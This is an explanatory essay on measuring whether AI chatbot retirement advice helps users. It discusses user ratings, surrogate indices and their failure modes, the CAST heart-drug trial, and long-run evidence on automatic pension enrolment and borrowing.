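Users are still the best source on whether they understood a reply and whether they can do what it recommends. Both affect how much good the advice does. If people who ignore it carry on as before, then

average benefit = *q* × *v*

where *q* is the share of users who follow the advice and *v* is the average benefit to those who do. Suppose saving 15 percent of pay would be worth $1,000 a year to each person who did it, but only 20 percent of users would manage it. Saving 10 percent would be worth $600, and 60 percent would manage that. The first recommendation is worth $200 per user and the second $360, so the less ambitious advice is better.

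Users can help developers estimate *q*, but developers have to estimate *v* in other ways, such as expert judgment or simulation. If *v* is negative, persuading more people to follow the advice does more harm. Developers therefore shouldn't reward a chatbot simply for getting people to follow its advice.

A user may rate a reply as perfectly clear and still not know whether the recommended 10 percent includes her employer's contribution. Developers can check whether users understood the advice by asking them to explain it in their own words and comparing the explanation with the reply.

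Developers can estimate how many people will act by asking users whether they intend to follow the advice and what might stop them, then checking a few weeks later whether their contribution rate has changed. Luettgau and colleagues found that a stated intention to follow the advice strongly predicted whether people later said they had followed it, but ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not. Users' reasons for not acting are also useful, since a user may be unable to afford the new rate or may not know how to change it.

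Users can also correct the facts behind the advice if the chatbot lists what it has assumed about their age, pay, debts and job plans and asks what is wrong, rather than asking whether they feel understood. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, the chatbot correctly recorded only 53 percent of the risk-taking investor's preferences, compared with 89 percent for a human expert. When it had misunderstood a participant and then used the interview to personalise its advice, the participant's ranking tended in the opposite direction to the expert's, with an average score of −0.23. Some mistakes arose because participants confused different types of stock, so the list should include only things people reliably know about themselves.

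To use ratings for training, developers can ask people to compare replies that make the same recommendation in different words. These comparisons can train a reward model to score better explanations of a 10 percent contribution rate more highly, without training it to score 6 percent above 10 percent because users would rather hear it. When the recommendations differ, developers can record what the user hopes to hear before the conversation, much as Conlon and Schwardmann asked people which way they were leaning, and then check whether replies score higher just for agreeing.

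Thumbs-up data come only from people who choose to click, so developers should put these questions to a random sample of users and look separately at those with low financial literacy. Blumberg reports that these users already get less personalised answers, and the average score could be good even if many of them cannot follow the replies.

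## Predicting long-run effects from early measures

Developers can also look at what people do after they get advice. A year later, pension and bank records show how much a user contributes, how much she has saved and what she owes. To use these records, developers need a way to estimate how a change in this year's contribution rate will affect her retirement.

One widely used tool is the surrogate index, which predicts the long-run outcome from several early measures. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) present it as an alternative to the common practice of deciding informally which short-term results matter most.

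### Combining two sets of data

The method needs data on two groups of people. The first group takes part in an experiment in which developers give some users the new advice and others the old. A year later, the developers record the early measures, *S*, such as the contribution rate. They also know each user's characteristics from before the advice, *X*, such as age and pay. They do not know the long-run outcome, *Y*, because nobody in the experiment has retired yet.

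The second group comes from older records of people who have reached retirement. These records contain *X*, *S* and *Y*, but don't show who received the advice. As *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) points out, neither data set contains all three of the treatment, the early measures and the long-run outcome.

Researchers start with the older records and estimate

*h*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

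which is the average long-run outcome among people with early measures *s* and characteristics *x*. They can do this with an ordinary regression or with machine learning. They then use *h* to predict an outcome for every person in the experiment. The estimated long-run effect is the average prediction for users who got the new advice minus the average for those who didn't.

If *h* is a weighted sum of the early measures, researchers can predict the long-run effect of the advice by multiplying its effect on each measure by that measure's weight and adding the results. Suppose the only early measure is the contribution rate, and in the older records each extra percentage point goes with $40,000 more net wealth (savings minus debts) at 65. If the advice raises the contribution rate by two points, its predicted effect is $80,000. This example uses net wealth to keep the arithmetic simple, although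 it is a poor substitute for lifetime well-being.

### Three assumptions

The prediction is right on average if three assumptions hold. The first, unconfounded treatment, means that only the advice makes the two groups in the experiment differ, after adjusting for *X*. Developers can arrange this by randomly assigning each user to a version of the chatbot. Even then, if developers see pension records only for users who agree to share them, and one version makes struggling savers less willing to share, that version will look better than it is.

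Comparability means that people with the same early measures and characteristics have the same average outcome in both data sets. A 35-year-old who contributes 10 percent of her pay in 2026 would need to have as much saved at 65, on average, as a similar woman who contributed 10 percent at 35 in 1996. The older records must also include people like those in the experiment. Records that cover only employees of large firms are a weak basis for predictions about freelancers.

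The surrogacy assumption is the hardest to defend. It holds if knowing who received the advice would not improve a prediction of the long-run outcome based on the early measures. The early measures must therefore capture every route by which the advice affects retirement, including debt, emergency savings and the choice of job. The early measures and the outcome must also have no hidden cause in common. Suppose two women contribute 10 percent, one because a chatbot told her to and the other because she chose that rate herself. The second woman is probably more patient and will probably save more in later years too. The assumption then fails, because knowing who got the advice helps to predict wealth at 65 even though the contribution rates are identical.

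Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions together have no testable implications when researchers have only the two data sets. A developer who uses the index therefore has to argue for the assumptions from knowledge of how people save.

### How a predicted gain can be a loss

The link of $40,000 per point in the older records is only partly due to contributing, because people with high contribution rates also tend to earn more and be more patient. Suppose raising a person's rate by one point adds only $25,000, which is the causal slope. Two extra points then add $50,000.

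Users also have to get the money for higher contributions from somewhere, and Choukhmane and Palmer found that UK workers borrowed part of it. If the advice leads to $30,000 of extra debt at 65, the gain shrinks to $20,000, a quarter of the predicted gain. If it leads to $60,000 of extra debt, users lose $10,000.

| | Prediction | Actual effect with $30,000 of debt | Actual effect with $60,000 of debt |
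|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one extra point | $40,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Value of two extra points | $80,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Extra debt at 65 | not counted | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Change in net wealth | +$80,000 | +$20,000 | −$10,000 |

The last column is an example of the surrogate paradox. The advice raises the contribution rate, and a higher rate is associated with more wealth, yet the advice makes people poorer. In this example, each extra point of contribution adds $25,000 to wealth, but the debt outweighs that benefit. The developers could avoid the mistake by including debt among the early measures, if debt after one year predicts debt at 65 well.

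The paradox can also occur without any side effect, if the advice changes the behaviour of the wrong people. The economist David McKenzie describes a milder version in the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*. Suppose a wage subsidy in Jordan gets more young women into work at 23. In older records, women who work at 23 usually also work at 30, so the index predicts a lasting gain. But most of the working women in those records always work, whereas the subsidy affects women who work only while they receive it.

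Suppose a retirement chatbot leads 80 percent of its users to raise their contribution rate by three points, but they let it slip back within a few years, so each point adds only $5,000 to their wealth at 65. The other 20 percent are steady savers who keep the same rate for decades. When the chatbot assures them that they are on track, they cut their rate by two points, and each point lowers their wealth at 65 by $60,000. The average contribution rate a year later is two points higher, but average wealth at 65 falls by $12,000. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, describe the same pattern for a streaming service that increases viewing among people who were unlikely to cancel anyway, slightly reduces it in another group, and ends up with fewer subscribers.

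### The heart-rhythm drugs

In a well-known medical case, judging a treatment by an early measure would have been fatal. A heart attack can leave a patient prone to extra heartbeats, which sometimes degenerate into a lethal rhythm. According to the standard account quoted in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, the extra beats therefore seemed dangerous in themselves. Drugs that suppressed them were expected to save lives.

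The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in heart attack survivors whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, randomly assigning them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), as Journal Watch (1991) reported. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as doctors wanted, but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) concludes that doing so with these drugs worsened survival.

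CAST doesn't show that the drugs harm everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended the result from a high-risk group of heart attack survivors to patients with quite different conditions. This is a failure of comparability in the opposite direction. The trial could expose the original mistake about the drugs within a year because deaths were common, but a similar mistake about retirement saving could go unnoticed for decades.

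### Tests against known long-run results

To test the index, researchers take an old experiment with a known long-run result, hide that result and try to predict it. Athey and colleagues did this with GAIN, a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work. A randomised trial in Riverside, with 5,445 participants, had found that the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers built their index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places and applied it to the early results from Riverside.

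| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Index prediction for nine years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

One quarter of data was not enough, but with six quarters the index came close to the true 6.4 points. Assuming that the effect so far would last would have produced a prediction nearly twice as large, because the early employment gains faded. The index allowed for this because it was based on data from the other places about how employment changes over time. Athey and colleagues also report that the index could have reduced the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, by 35 percent.

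The researchers had the complete data, so they could also check the assumptions. Surrogacy clearly failed with one to three quarters of data but looked reasonable with six. Comparability failed even with six, because Riverside participants had nine-year employment about one point lower than people elsewhere with the same early record. This caused little error in the estimated effect, probably because a shortfall that affects treated and untreated people equally cancels out when researchers subtract one group's outcome from the other's.

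The prediction still depends heavily on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The test was also fairly easy, because the outcome, average employment over 36 quarters, included the first six quarters, and the other three places had run the same programme. Developers of retirement advice would have a harder task, because they would be predicting wealth or well-being from contribution rates, using records of people who never talked to a chatbot.

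Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a broader test on nine randomised trials from low- and middle-income countries. The treatments included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and follow-ups ranged from 5 to 20 years. The researchers used each trial's own control group to learn how early measures predict long-run outcomes, which made comparability as plausible as possible.

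The index still underestimated the effects by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, which is about half the average true effect of 0.105. The error varied widely, and some predictions were too high. Bernard and colleagues suspect that the early measures missed some of the ways the treatments worked. They also found no sign that the bias was smaller when the index predicted outcomes more accurately in the control group. A developer therefore can't validate an index by showing that contribution rates predict later wealth well.

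Noise is another reason for predictions to be too small. In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026) consider *k* early measures that all reflect one underlying quantity, each with its own random error. If the quantity has variance *σ*²_S and each error has variance *σ*²_E, the index recovers only this share of the true effect:

*k* *σ*²_S / (*k* *σ*²_S + *σ*²_E)

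When the two variances are equal, one measure recovers half of the effect, four recover 80 percent and nine recover 90 percent. One month's pension contribution is a noisy measure of a saving habit because bonuses and missed payments can change it, so a year of monthly records is much better. But if nobody measured a saver's debt, adding more contribution records won't show it.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, but that would be unsafe for retirement advice. In their trials, the predictions were generally too close to zero, so a harmful treatment would tend to look less harmful than it was. In the debt example, the prediction was at least $60,000 too high.

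One clear advantage of the index is its precision. In the nine trials, its standard errors were on average 52 percent as large as those from the actual long-run outcomes, because the prediction leaves out the luck that affects people after the early measures are taken. Getting the same precision from the real outcomes would take nearly four times as many participants. But the standard error doesn't include the bias, so a chatbot company with millions of users could get a very precise estimate of 0.055 when the true value was 0.105.

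### What online platforms have found

Technology companies face the same problem over shorter periods, since they usually test a change for days or weeks but want to know its effect over many months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that sign reversals, in which a change helps at first and harms later or the reverse, were rare. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for instance, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time.

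The exceptions are more worrying for anyone who trains a chatbot. Participants said reversals were more common when companies changed prices, got more money from a game's players, or changed how much weight they gave to the quality of content. Facebook once removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Improving quality can have the opposite pattern. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, people watched 0.5 percent less after three weeks but more than the comparison group after three months.

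Much good financial advice could follow a similar pattern. If a chatbot tells someone to pay off her credit card before raising her pension contribution, the advice lowers her contribution rate this year, so a developer who looks only at that rate would count it as harmful.

The low rate of reversals at platforms is also weak evidence about retirement. Platforms mostly compare early activity with later activity, which is closer to predicting next year's contribution rate than to predicting well-being at 80. Platforms can also tolerate mistakes because many are reversible. If a company runs 10,000 experiments a year and gets 5 percent of the decisions wrong, it can undo many of those 500 changes when it notices, but a saver can't go back and change how much she saved in her thirties.

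Participants expected bias in any index that researchers build from ordinary records rather than experiments. People with a lot of free time, for example, use a platform more now and are more likely to stay, even if heavier use doesn't cause them to stay. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, several methods based on such records gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. Two organisations reported that their indices usually led to the right decision despite such bias.

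The participants preferred to learn the link between early and late results from past experiments. Bibaut and colleagues, who worked at Netflix, show how this removes hidden confounding. If many past experiments changed viewing at random, researchers can see what happened to subscriptions in the experiments that raised viewing most, without differences in people's free time distorting the comparison. Few platforms have enough long experiments to do this well, and a company that started giving retirement advice in 2023 has none that reach retirement.

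### Correcting for a hidden cause

Without such experiments, researchers can sometimes correct for a hidden cause using imperfect indicators of it. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) presents a method that requires two such indicators, *W* and *Z*. The paper calls them proxies, meaning stand-ins for the hidden cause, not for the outcome.

Suppose the hidden cause is patience, and it accounts for the whole gap between the $40,000 slope in the older records and the $25,000 causal slope. *W* could be a score from a patience questionnaire that people in both data sets answered beforehand. *Z* could be a score from a different questionnaire that only people in the older records answered.

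Simply adjusting for *W* would not be enough, because the score is a rough measure. If half of its variation is noise, and patience has a correlation of 0.5 with the contribution rate, the adjustment brings the slope down only from $40,000 to about $34,000. *Z* can remove the rest of the bias. Its errors are unrelated to those in *W*, so whatever the two scores have in common, among people with the same contribution rate, must come from patience. In the older records, researchers look for a function *h* that satisfies

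E[*Y* | *Z*, *S*, *X*] = E[*h*(*W*, *S*, *X*) | *Z*, *S*, *X*]

In this example, the solution gives each extra point of contributions a weight of $25,000 and attributes the rest of the difference in wealth to patience. The researchers then average *h* within each group in the experiment and subtract one average from the other, as with the ordinary index. Patience cancels out because the developers assigned the advice at random, and the predicted effect of two extra points is $50,000.

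Hung and Chen tested the method on Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. They randomly split the data from a randomised trial in half and hid the long-run outcome in one half and the treatment in the other. They then used earnings and employment in the second and third years to predict the programme's effect on weekly earnings in the fourth.

| Method | Effect on weekly earnings | Standard error |
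|---|---|---|
| Actual trial result | $15.30 | $5.49 |
| Ordinary surrogate index | $7.05 | $3.70 |
| Ordinary index, adjusted for both indicators | $7.30 | $3.69 |
| Proximal surrogate index | $16.43 | $7.92 |

Hung and Chen think the ordinary index did badly because trainees gave up earnings early on to earn more later. In the records, low early earnings usually meant low ability, so the index treated this investment as a bad sign.

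The proximal estimate is much closer to the truth, but its 95 percent interval runs from about $1 to $32, which includes the ordinary index's estimate too. The method also replaces one set of untested assumptions with another. *W* and the early measures must not affect each other, except through the hidden cause and the known characteristics. *Z* must have no link to the outcome once researchers account for the early measures, those characteristics and the hidden cause. In the Job Corps test, *W* was a high-school equivalency certificate and *Z* was having English as a mother tongue. Having English as a mother tongue could easily affect later earnings in ways that the early measures miss.

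The method also doesn't help when advice affects the outcome through a route that nobody measured. Like the ordinary index, Hung and Chen's method relies on the assumption that the treatment works only through the early measures. If the advice leads to $60,000 of debt that the developers don't record, the proximal index will predict a gain of $50,000 when users actually lose $10,000.

### From months to decades

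None of these tests covers the 30 years between a saver's 35th birthday and her 65th, let alone the years after that. The platform evidence extends to about two years, GAIN to nine years, and the longest of the nine trials to 20 years. Bernard and colleagues found inconclusive evidence on whether the bias grows as the outcome gets further away.

Effects over decades are likely to be harder to predict, partly because they depend on investment returns. Someone who earns $50,000 and contributes one extra percentage point puts in $500 more a year. Over 30 years this grows to about $47,000 if investments earn 7 percent a year after inflation, but only about $24,000 if they earn 3 percent. An index built on people who retired after a long rise in stock prices would exaggerate the benefit of contributing if future returns are lower. Unlike the shortfall in Riverside, this error doesn't cancel out,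 because it changes the value of each extra percentage point contributed.

The surrogate index assumes that a treatment happens once and that the early measures capture all its effects. Sigerson and colleagues note that a permanent change to a digital service violates this assumption because it keeps affecting people after the experiment ends. Similarly, a saver who consults the same chatbot every year will get advice at 50 that no measure taken at 36 could have captured.

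Developers could predict in stages, from one year to five, from five to 15 and so on, and check each stage against people whose later results are known. Predicting in stages makes it easier to find matching older records, but errors accumulate. If each stage recovers 80 percent of the true effect, four stages recover only 41 percent.

Researchers can also keep checking the index's predictions as time passes. An index built on first-year data should predict the third-year contribution rates and debts of the people in the experiment. If it can't, there is little reason to trust its predictions for the 30th year. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a problem such as growing debt may not appear until after the third year.

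Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have correctly predicted long-run effects in several experiments. For retirement saving, automatic enrolment is probably the best place to start, because economists have followed workers long enough to see the early gains in saving shrink.

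## What automatic enrolment shows about early measures

Since the late 1990s, economists have compared employees who were enrolled in a pension automatically with employees who had to sign up. The first results came within about a year and looked excellent. Later studies followed people for longer, counted their bank accounts and debts as well as their pensions, and found much smaller gains. A developer who judged retirement advice by first-year contribution rates could overestimate its benefits by a similar amount.

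### The early results

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studied a large US health care and insurance company. Employees hired before April 1998 had to sign up for the 401(k) plan. The company enrolled those hired later at 3 percent of pay unless they opted out. Among employees who had worked there for 3 to 15 months, 37 percent of the earlier group and 86 percent of the later group were in the plan.

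The effect on contributions was much smaller. Participants who had signed up themselves contributed 7.4 percent of pay on average, while those hired under automatic enrolment contributed 4.4 percent, because most of them stayed at the default rate of 3 percent. If we include people who contributed nothing, the average rose only from about 2.7 to 3.8 percent of pay. Madrian and Shea also estimate that about 12 percent of the later group would have joined anyway at a different, usually higher, rate but stayed at the default.

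*Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2004) proposed a way to raise contribution rates that start low. Employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension, so their take-home pay never falls. *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis* (Benartzi and Thaler, 2013) reports that at the first company to offer this plan, 78 percent of employees who were offered it joined. Their contribution rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent in just under four years. Some employers later made yearly increases the default, which is called auto-escalation.

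Participation and first-year contributions were natural measures of success because employers already record both, and researchers can compare people hired just before and just after a change without waiting long. But when an employee leaves, another company records her later saving, and neither company records her debts.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, say their early work helped lead to a 2006 US law that encouraged automatic enrolment. A 2022 law requires most new 401(k) plans to use automatic enrolment and auto-escalation.

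Madrian and Shea also gave an early warning, based on their own simulations, that automatic enrolment could reduce total 401(k) savings after only a few years because so many people stayed at the low default. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes the passage.

### From 2.6 points to 0.6

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) uses records from nine US firms. Four had introduced automatic enrolment, two had added auto-escalation to existing automatic enrolment, and three had introduced both together. The paper compares 62,430 employees hired in the year after these changes with 55,937 hired in the year before.

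They measured what each employee still had in the retirement system after leaving the firm, assuming that investments earned 5 percent a year. They then calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same amount. Suppose an employee contributes 3 percent of pay and her employer matches it. She leaves after two years, before the match vests, and withdraws half of what remains. Her account received 6 percent of pay, but her equivalent rate is 1.5 percent. If she does the same in every job, she will retire with the savings of someone who put away 1.5 percent throughout.

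The table shows the policies' effect on this rate, in percentage points of pay. Each row adds one correction to the row above, and the last column weights all firms equally.

| Calculation | Automatic enrolment | Auto-escalation | Both together | All nine firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend first-year results, assuming 85% accept escalation | 2.20 | 1.82 | 3.50 | 2.6 |
| Use actual acceptance of the first escalation | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 | 2.2 |
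| Use five years of contributions | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 | 1.8 |
| Subtract employer money lost on leaving | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 | 1.4 |
| Subtract cash withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.6 |

A reader of the early studies might reasonably have predicted the figure in the first row, which is more than four times the final estimate. For someone who earns $50,000, 2.6 points is $1,300 a year and 0.6 points is $300. Over 40 years at a 5 percent return, those yearly amounts would grow to about $157,000 and $36,000.

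The 85 percent for automatic contribution increases in the first row comes from an earlier study by Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler. For most of their plans, they could see only whether employees had opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contribution rates went up. In a wider sample of 21 plans, 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. Some of the others were already at or above their plan's maximum for automatic increases, but even among employees below the maximum, only 54 percent accepted the first increase.

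Acceptance may be higher elsewhere. It was 63 percent after one year in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. When Choi and colleagues assumed Vanguard's acceptance rates, their estimate of the final effect rose to 0.87 points for auto-escalation and 1.11 for both policies together, still far below the first row.

Employees who had to sign up often enrolled later, or raised their rates faster than those who started at the default. At the firms with auto-escalation, employees hired before the change raised their rates almost as quickly without it. Most people who accepted an automatic increase would probably have made a similar increase themselves. Savers are also less passive than the early studies suggested. At the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, about half of those still employed after five years had changed their rate at least twice since their fourth month.

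Between 43 and 90 percent of employees left within five years, depending on the firm and the year they were hired. At four of the nine firms, anyone who left within three years lost the whole employer match because it had not yet vested.

Withdrawals account for the largest drop in the table. On average, departing employees took 42 percent of their balances in cash. Employers could close accounts of less than $1,000 and send the employee a cheque, so almost all the money in those accounts left the retirement system. Employees withdrew about half the money in accounts between $1,000 and $5,000, and 16 percent or less in accounts above $20,000. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so it raises the share of money that people withdraw.

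The firms with the largest early gains in participation did not always have the largest eventual gains in contributions. One firm with a 2 percent default raised participation by 72 percentage points in the fourth month, but raised its equivalent contribution rate by only 0.2 points. Another, with a 4 percent default, raised participation by 30 points and the equivalent rate by 0.9. Ranking these two policies by participation would therefore put them in the wrong order, although the default alone does not explain the gap because the firms had different workforces.

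The final 0.6 is also partly a projection. Choi and colleagues observed employees for up to five years, simulated the later years of those who stayed longer, and assumed that people would behave the same way in every later job. Only nine of the 86 automatic policies in their data met the study's requirements. Fortune (2024) reports that Choi wants more research for this reason, since hundreds of thousands of other workplaces have such plans.

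The evidence that the effect shrinks is stronger than the evidence for exactly how much it shrinks. The same causes appear in much larger samples. Choi and colleagues cite a study of more than 2 million savers in which 40 percent of departing workers cashed out their whole account. A surrogate index built on the records of people who signed up themselves would miss much of this shrinkage, because the surrogacy assumption fails when automatically enrolled savers later behave differently from self-enrolled savers with the same first-year contribution rate.

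### Money outside the pension

Even savings that stay in a pension may not make someone richer, because they may have borrowed to replace the pay that went into it. The best evidence on borrowing comes from Britain, which introduced automatic enrolment gradually. The pensions regulator gave employers with 2 to 29 employees different starting dates based on the last two digits of their payroll tax number, which are effectively random. *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues, 2024) uses these dates to compare people enrolled for longer and shorter periods, linking their pension records to credit files.

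Over the first 41 months, each month of enrolment added £33 to £39 to the average participant's pension and £7 to unsecured debt, such as personal loans and overdrafts. Borrowing offset about a fifth of the new pension savings. Employers and tax relief paid for more than half of those savings. The extra debt was about half of what employees contributed themselves, according to the first version of the study by Beshears and colleagues.

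Despite the extra debt, people had less trouble repaying their loans. After 41 months, the share with a default in the previous six years was 1.6 percentage points lower, a fall of 13 percent, and credit scores were slightly higher. The researchers do not know why people borrowed more. Some may have failed to adjust their spending to lower take-home pay, while others may have sensibly spent part of the money their employer was now adding.

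Mortgage balances rose by £120 for each month of enrolment, about three times the increase in pension savings. People who take out a mortgage usually get a home as well, so the effect on their wealth depends on what the home is worth. Subtracting all debt from pension savings without counting the home would make it look as if automatic enrolment had made people much poorer.

Choukhmane and Palmer studied Britain's later increases in minimum contributions and found that workers cut their spending by only £0.34 for each £1 of take-home pay they lost. When the data ended, 19 months after the first increase, affected workers had about £150 less in their current accounts than expected, £100 more credit card debt and £150 more in other loans, excluding mortgages. People with little in the bank cut their spending most, while the researchers could not detect a cut among the third with the largest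 deposits.

These results differ somewhat from those of the earlier roll-out, in which credit card debt did not rise significantly. The workers were different, and a first contribution of 1 percent of pay is easier to absorb than one of 5 percent. Choukhmane and Palmer also had no random assignment, so they compared people who contributed little before the increases with people who already contributed more, and adjusted for earlier differences between the two groups.

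The £0.34 estimate is itself an early measure. People with large deposits can draw on them to maintain their spending, but only for a while. The share that comes from lower spending may therefore grow, so a two-year study could understate how much new saving a policy eventually produces.

### Why spending matters for welfare

Choukhmane and Palmer explain how to convert such responses into a gain or loss in well-being. Their formula uses the same *p* as before, the extra weight a planner gives to the saver's future. For a small change in policy, if we ignore redistribution between rich and poor,

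welfare gain = average of *p* × (*r* × *k* + *g*)

Here *r* is the extra amount a person contributes, *k* is the share of it that comes from lower spending, and *g* is any extra subsidy she receives minus any extra tax she pays. Economists average the result over everyone the policy affects.

The part in brackets is the extra money the person will have later. If she contributes £100 and cuts her spending by £34, only £34 is new saving. She would have had the other £66 later anyway, as money in the bank or as a smaller debt. A subsidy increases the amount she will have later, and a tax reduces it.

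If *p* is zero, a small push to save more brings no gain, because the saver has already balanced the present against the future as well as the planner could.

Suppose a chatbot can give one of two pieces of advice to equal numbers of comfortable and stretched savers. Comfortable savers already plan well, so their *p* is 0, and only 10 percent of any extra contribution they make comes from spending less. Stretched savers have a *p* of 0.4, and 80 percent of any extra contribution they make comes from spending less.

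| | Advice X | Advice Y |
|---|---|---|
| Extra contribution by comfortable savers | £100 | £10 |
| Extra contribution by stretched savers | £20 | £70 |
| Average extra contribution | £60 | £40 |
| Average welfare gain | £3.20 | £11.20 |

Advice X raises contributions by 1.5 times as much as advice Y but produces less than a third of the benefit. Using the average *p* of 0.2 and the average *k* of 0.45 would still wrongly rank X above Y, with gains of £5.40 and £3.60. Developers need to know who responds to the advice as well as how much people respond on average.

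A poorly targeted subsidy can turn an average gain into a loss. If the government supported advice X by giving each comfortable saver £20 and taxing each stretched saver £20, the average gain of £3.20 would become a loss of £0.80, although contributions would still be £60 higher.

Choukhmane and Palmer find similar problems when they simulate real policies in a life-cycle model. Doubling the average employer match brought almost no gain on average, because people who already saved enough were the most likely to take it up. Automatic enrolment alone was worth about the same as a 0.1 percent increase in spending throughout retirement. Britain's combination of automatic enrolment and higher minimum contributions was worth 0.5 percent on average. People with present bias gained 1.4 percent, while others lost 0.7 percent, partly because employers lowered wages to cover their own contributions.

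The formula doesn't justify training a chatbot to make people spend less. People with little in the bank cut their spending most when their pay falls, so the chatbot would learn to press hardest for cuts from the people who can least afford them. Spending less helps only if the person was giving her own future too little weight, and nobody can work out *p* from a bank statement.

### Evidence that the policies still help

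Pension contributions can produce lasting new savings, at least when people cannot opt out. Chetty and colleagues (2014) studied Danish workers whose employers required different contributions. *Borrowing to Save?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2020) reports their finding that workers who moved to a firm with a mandatory rate one percentage point higher saved about 0.8 percentage points more of their income in total, and that the difference lasted for the next ten years. Lower saving elsewhere therefore offset about 20 percent of the extra contribution. The paper on the UK roll-out puts the Danish offset at about 30 percent, but by either figure most of the money was new saving.

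Employees can undo automatic enrolment more easily than a mandatory contribution. In one set of US firms, about half of employees had left the default contribution rate within two years. The Danish result is therefore better evidence that pension saving can last than that defaults cause it to last.

*Borrowing to Save?* examined how automatic enrolment in a retirement plan affected civilian employees of the US Army. The government began automatically enrolling new employees at 3 percent of pay in August 2010. Beshears and colleagues compared 26,802 people hired in the following year with 32,072 hired in the year before. About four years after hiring, automatic enrolment had increased total contributions by 4.1 percent of a year's salary. Credit scores were practically unchanged. Debt other than car loans and first mortgages was lower by 0.6 percent of salary (95 percent interval from 2.4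 percent lower to 1.2 percent higher).

This is good evidence against a large rise in financial distress, but it does not contradict the British results. A rise in debt of 1.2 percent of salary would offset more than a quarter of the extra contributions, so the Army data are consistent with an offset of a fifth. The British study could detect a smaller effect because it had many more people.

Choi and colleagues still think automatic policies help. The final effects are positive on average, and at the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, the 0.6-point increase was equal to 19 percent of what employees would have saved otherwise. The policies also cost little, so the researchers think they are probably cost-effective.

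Money withdrawn early from a pension can still help the saver. Munnell points out in *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?* that a few thousand dollars may be welcome to someone between jobs. Choi and colleagues' measure excludes this benefit because it counts only what remains for retirement. If the target is well-being over a whole life, a withdrawal that pays the rent during unemployment may be one of the best uses of the account.

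### Effects over a lifetime

*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) examines longer-term effects using data from more than 100 US plans and a representative group of UK workers. Automatic enrolment raised saving after 12 months, but much of the gain had disappeared by 36 months. It also reduced inequality in savings, because people who would otherwise have saved little gained the most.

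Choukhmane then built a life-cycle model of a whole working life and concluded that the long-run effect on wealth is negligible except among the lowest earners, because people offset the early gain by saving less later. Employees also contributed less at their next job if they had to sign up for its pension. Choi and colleagues assume that every later employer has the same rules, so they do not account for this drop.

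In the model, a switching cost of only about $250 explains why people stay at a default. Goldin and Reck estimated an average of $2,028 at one firm. An employee who can save more later loses little by waiting, so even a small cost can make her put off the decision. An economist who ignores her later choices has to assume a much larger cost to explain the same delay.

Nobody has watched these workers retire, so the lifetime result depends on the model. To test the model, Choukhmane estimated an earlier version on 34 US plans and used it to predict behaviour in 86 others and in UK data. It predicted well, but this confirms its predictions only for the years in the data, not for the decades after them.

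### Lessons for AI advice

To find out whether retirement advice works, a developer should look at the user's whole balance sheet. With the user's permission, the developer should record pension contributions, bank deposits, unsecured debt, missed payments and spending, and list mortgages separately alongside the value of the home. Adding everything into one number would hide results like the one researchers found in Britain, where people borrowed more but defaulted less.

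Developers also need to keep following people after they leave a job or stop using the chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people get advice and 400 are still using the chatbot three years later. If those 400 have raised their contribution rate by three points and the others have not changed theirs, the average gain across all 1,000 is 1.2 points, not three. Job changes are especially important to track because people can lose their employer's match and cash out their savings at the same time. A chatbot that helps someone keep $5,000 invested when she changes jobs may do more for her retirement than one that gets her to enrol a few months earlier, but first-year contributions wouldn't show that benefit.

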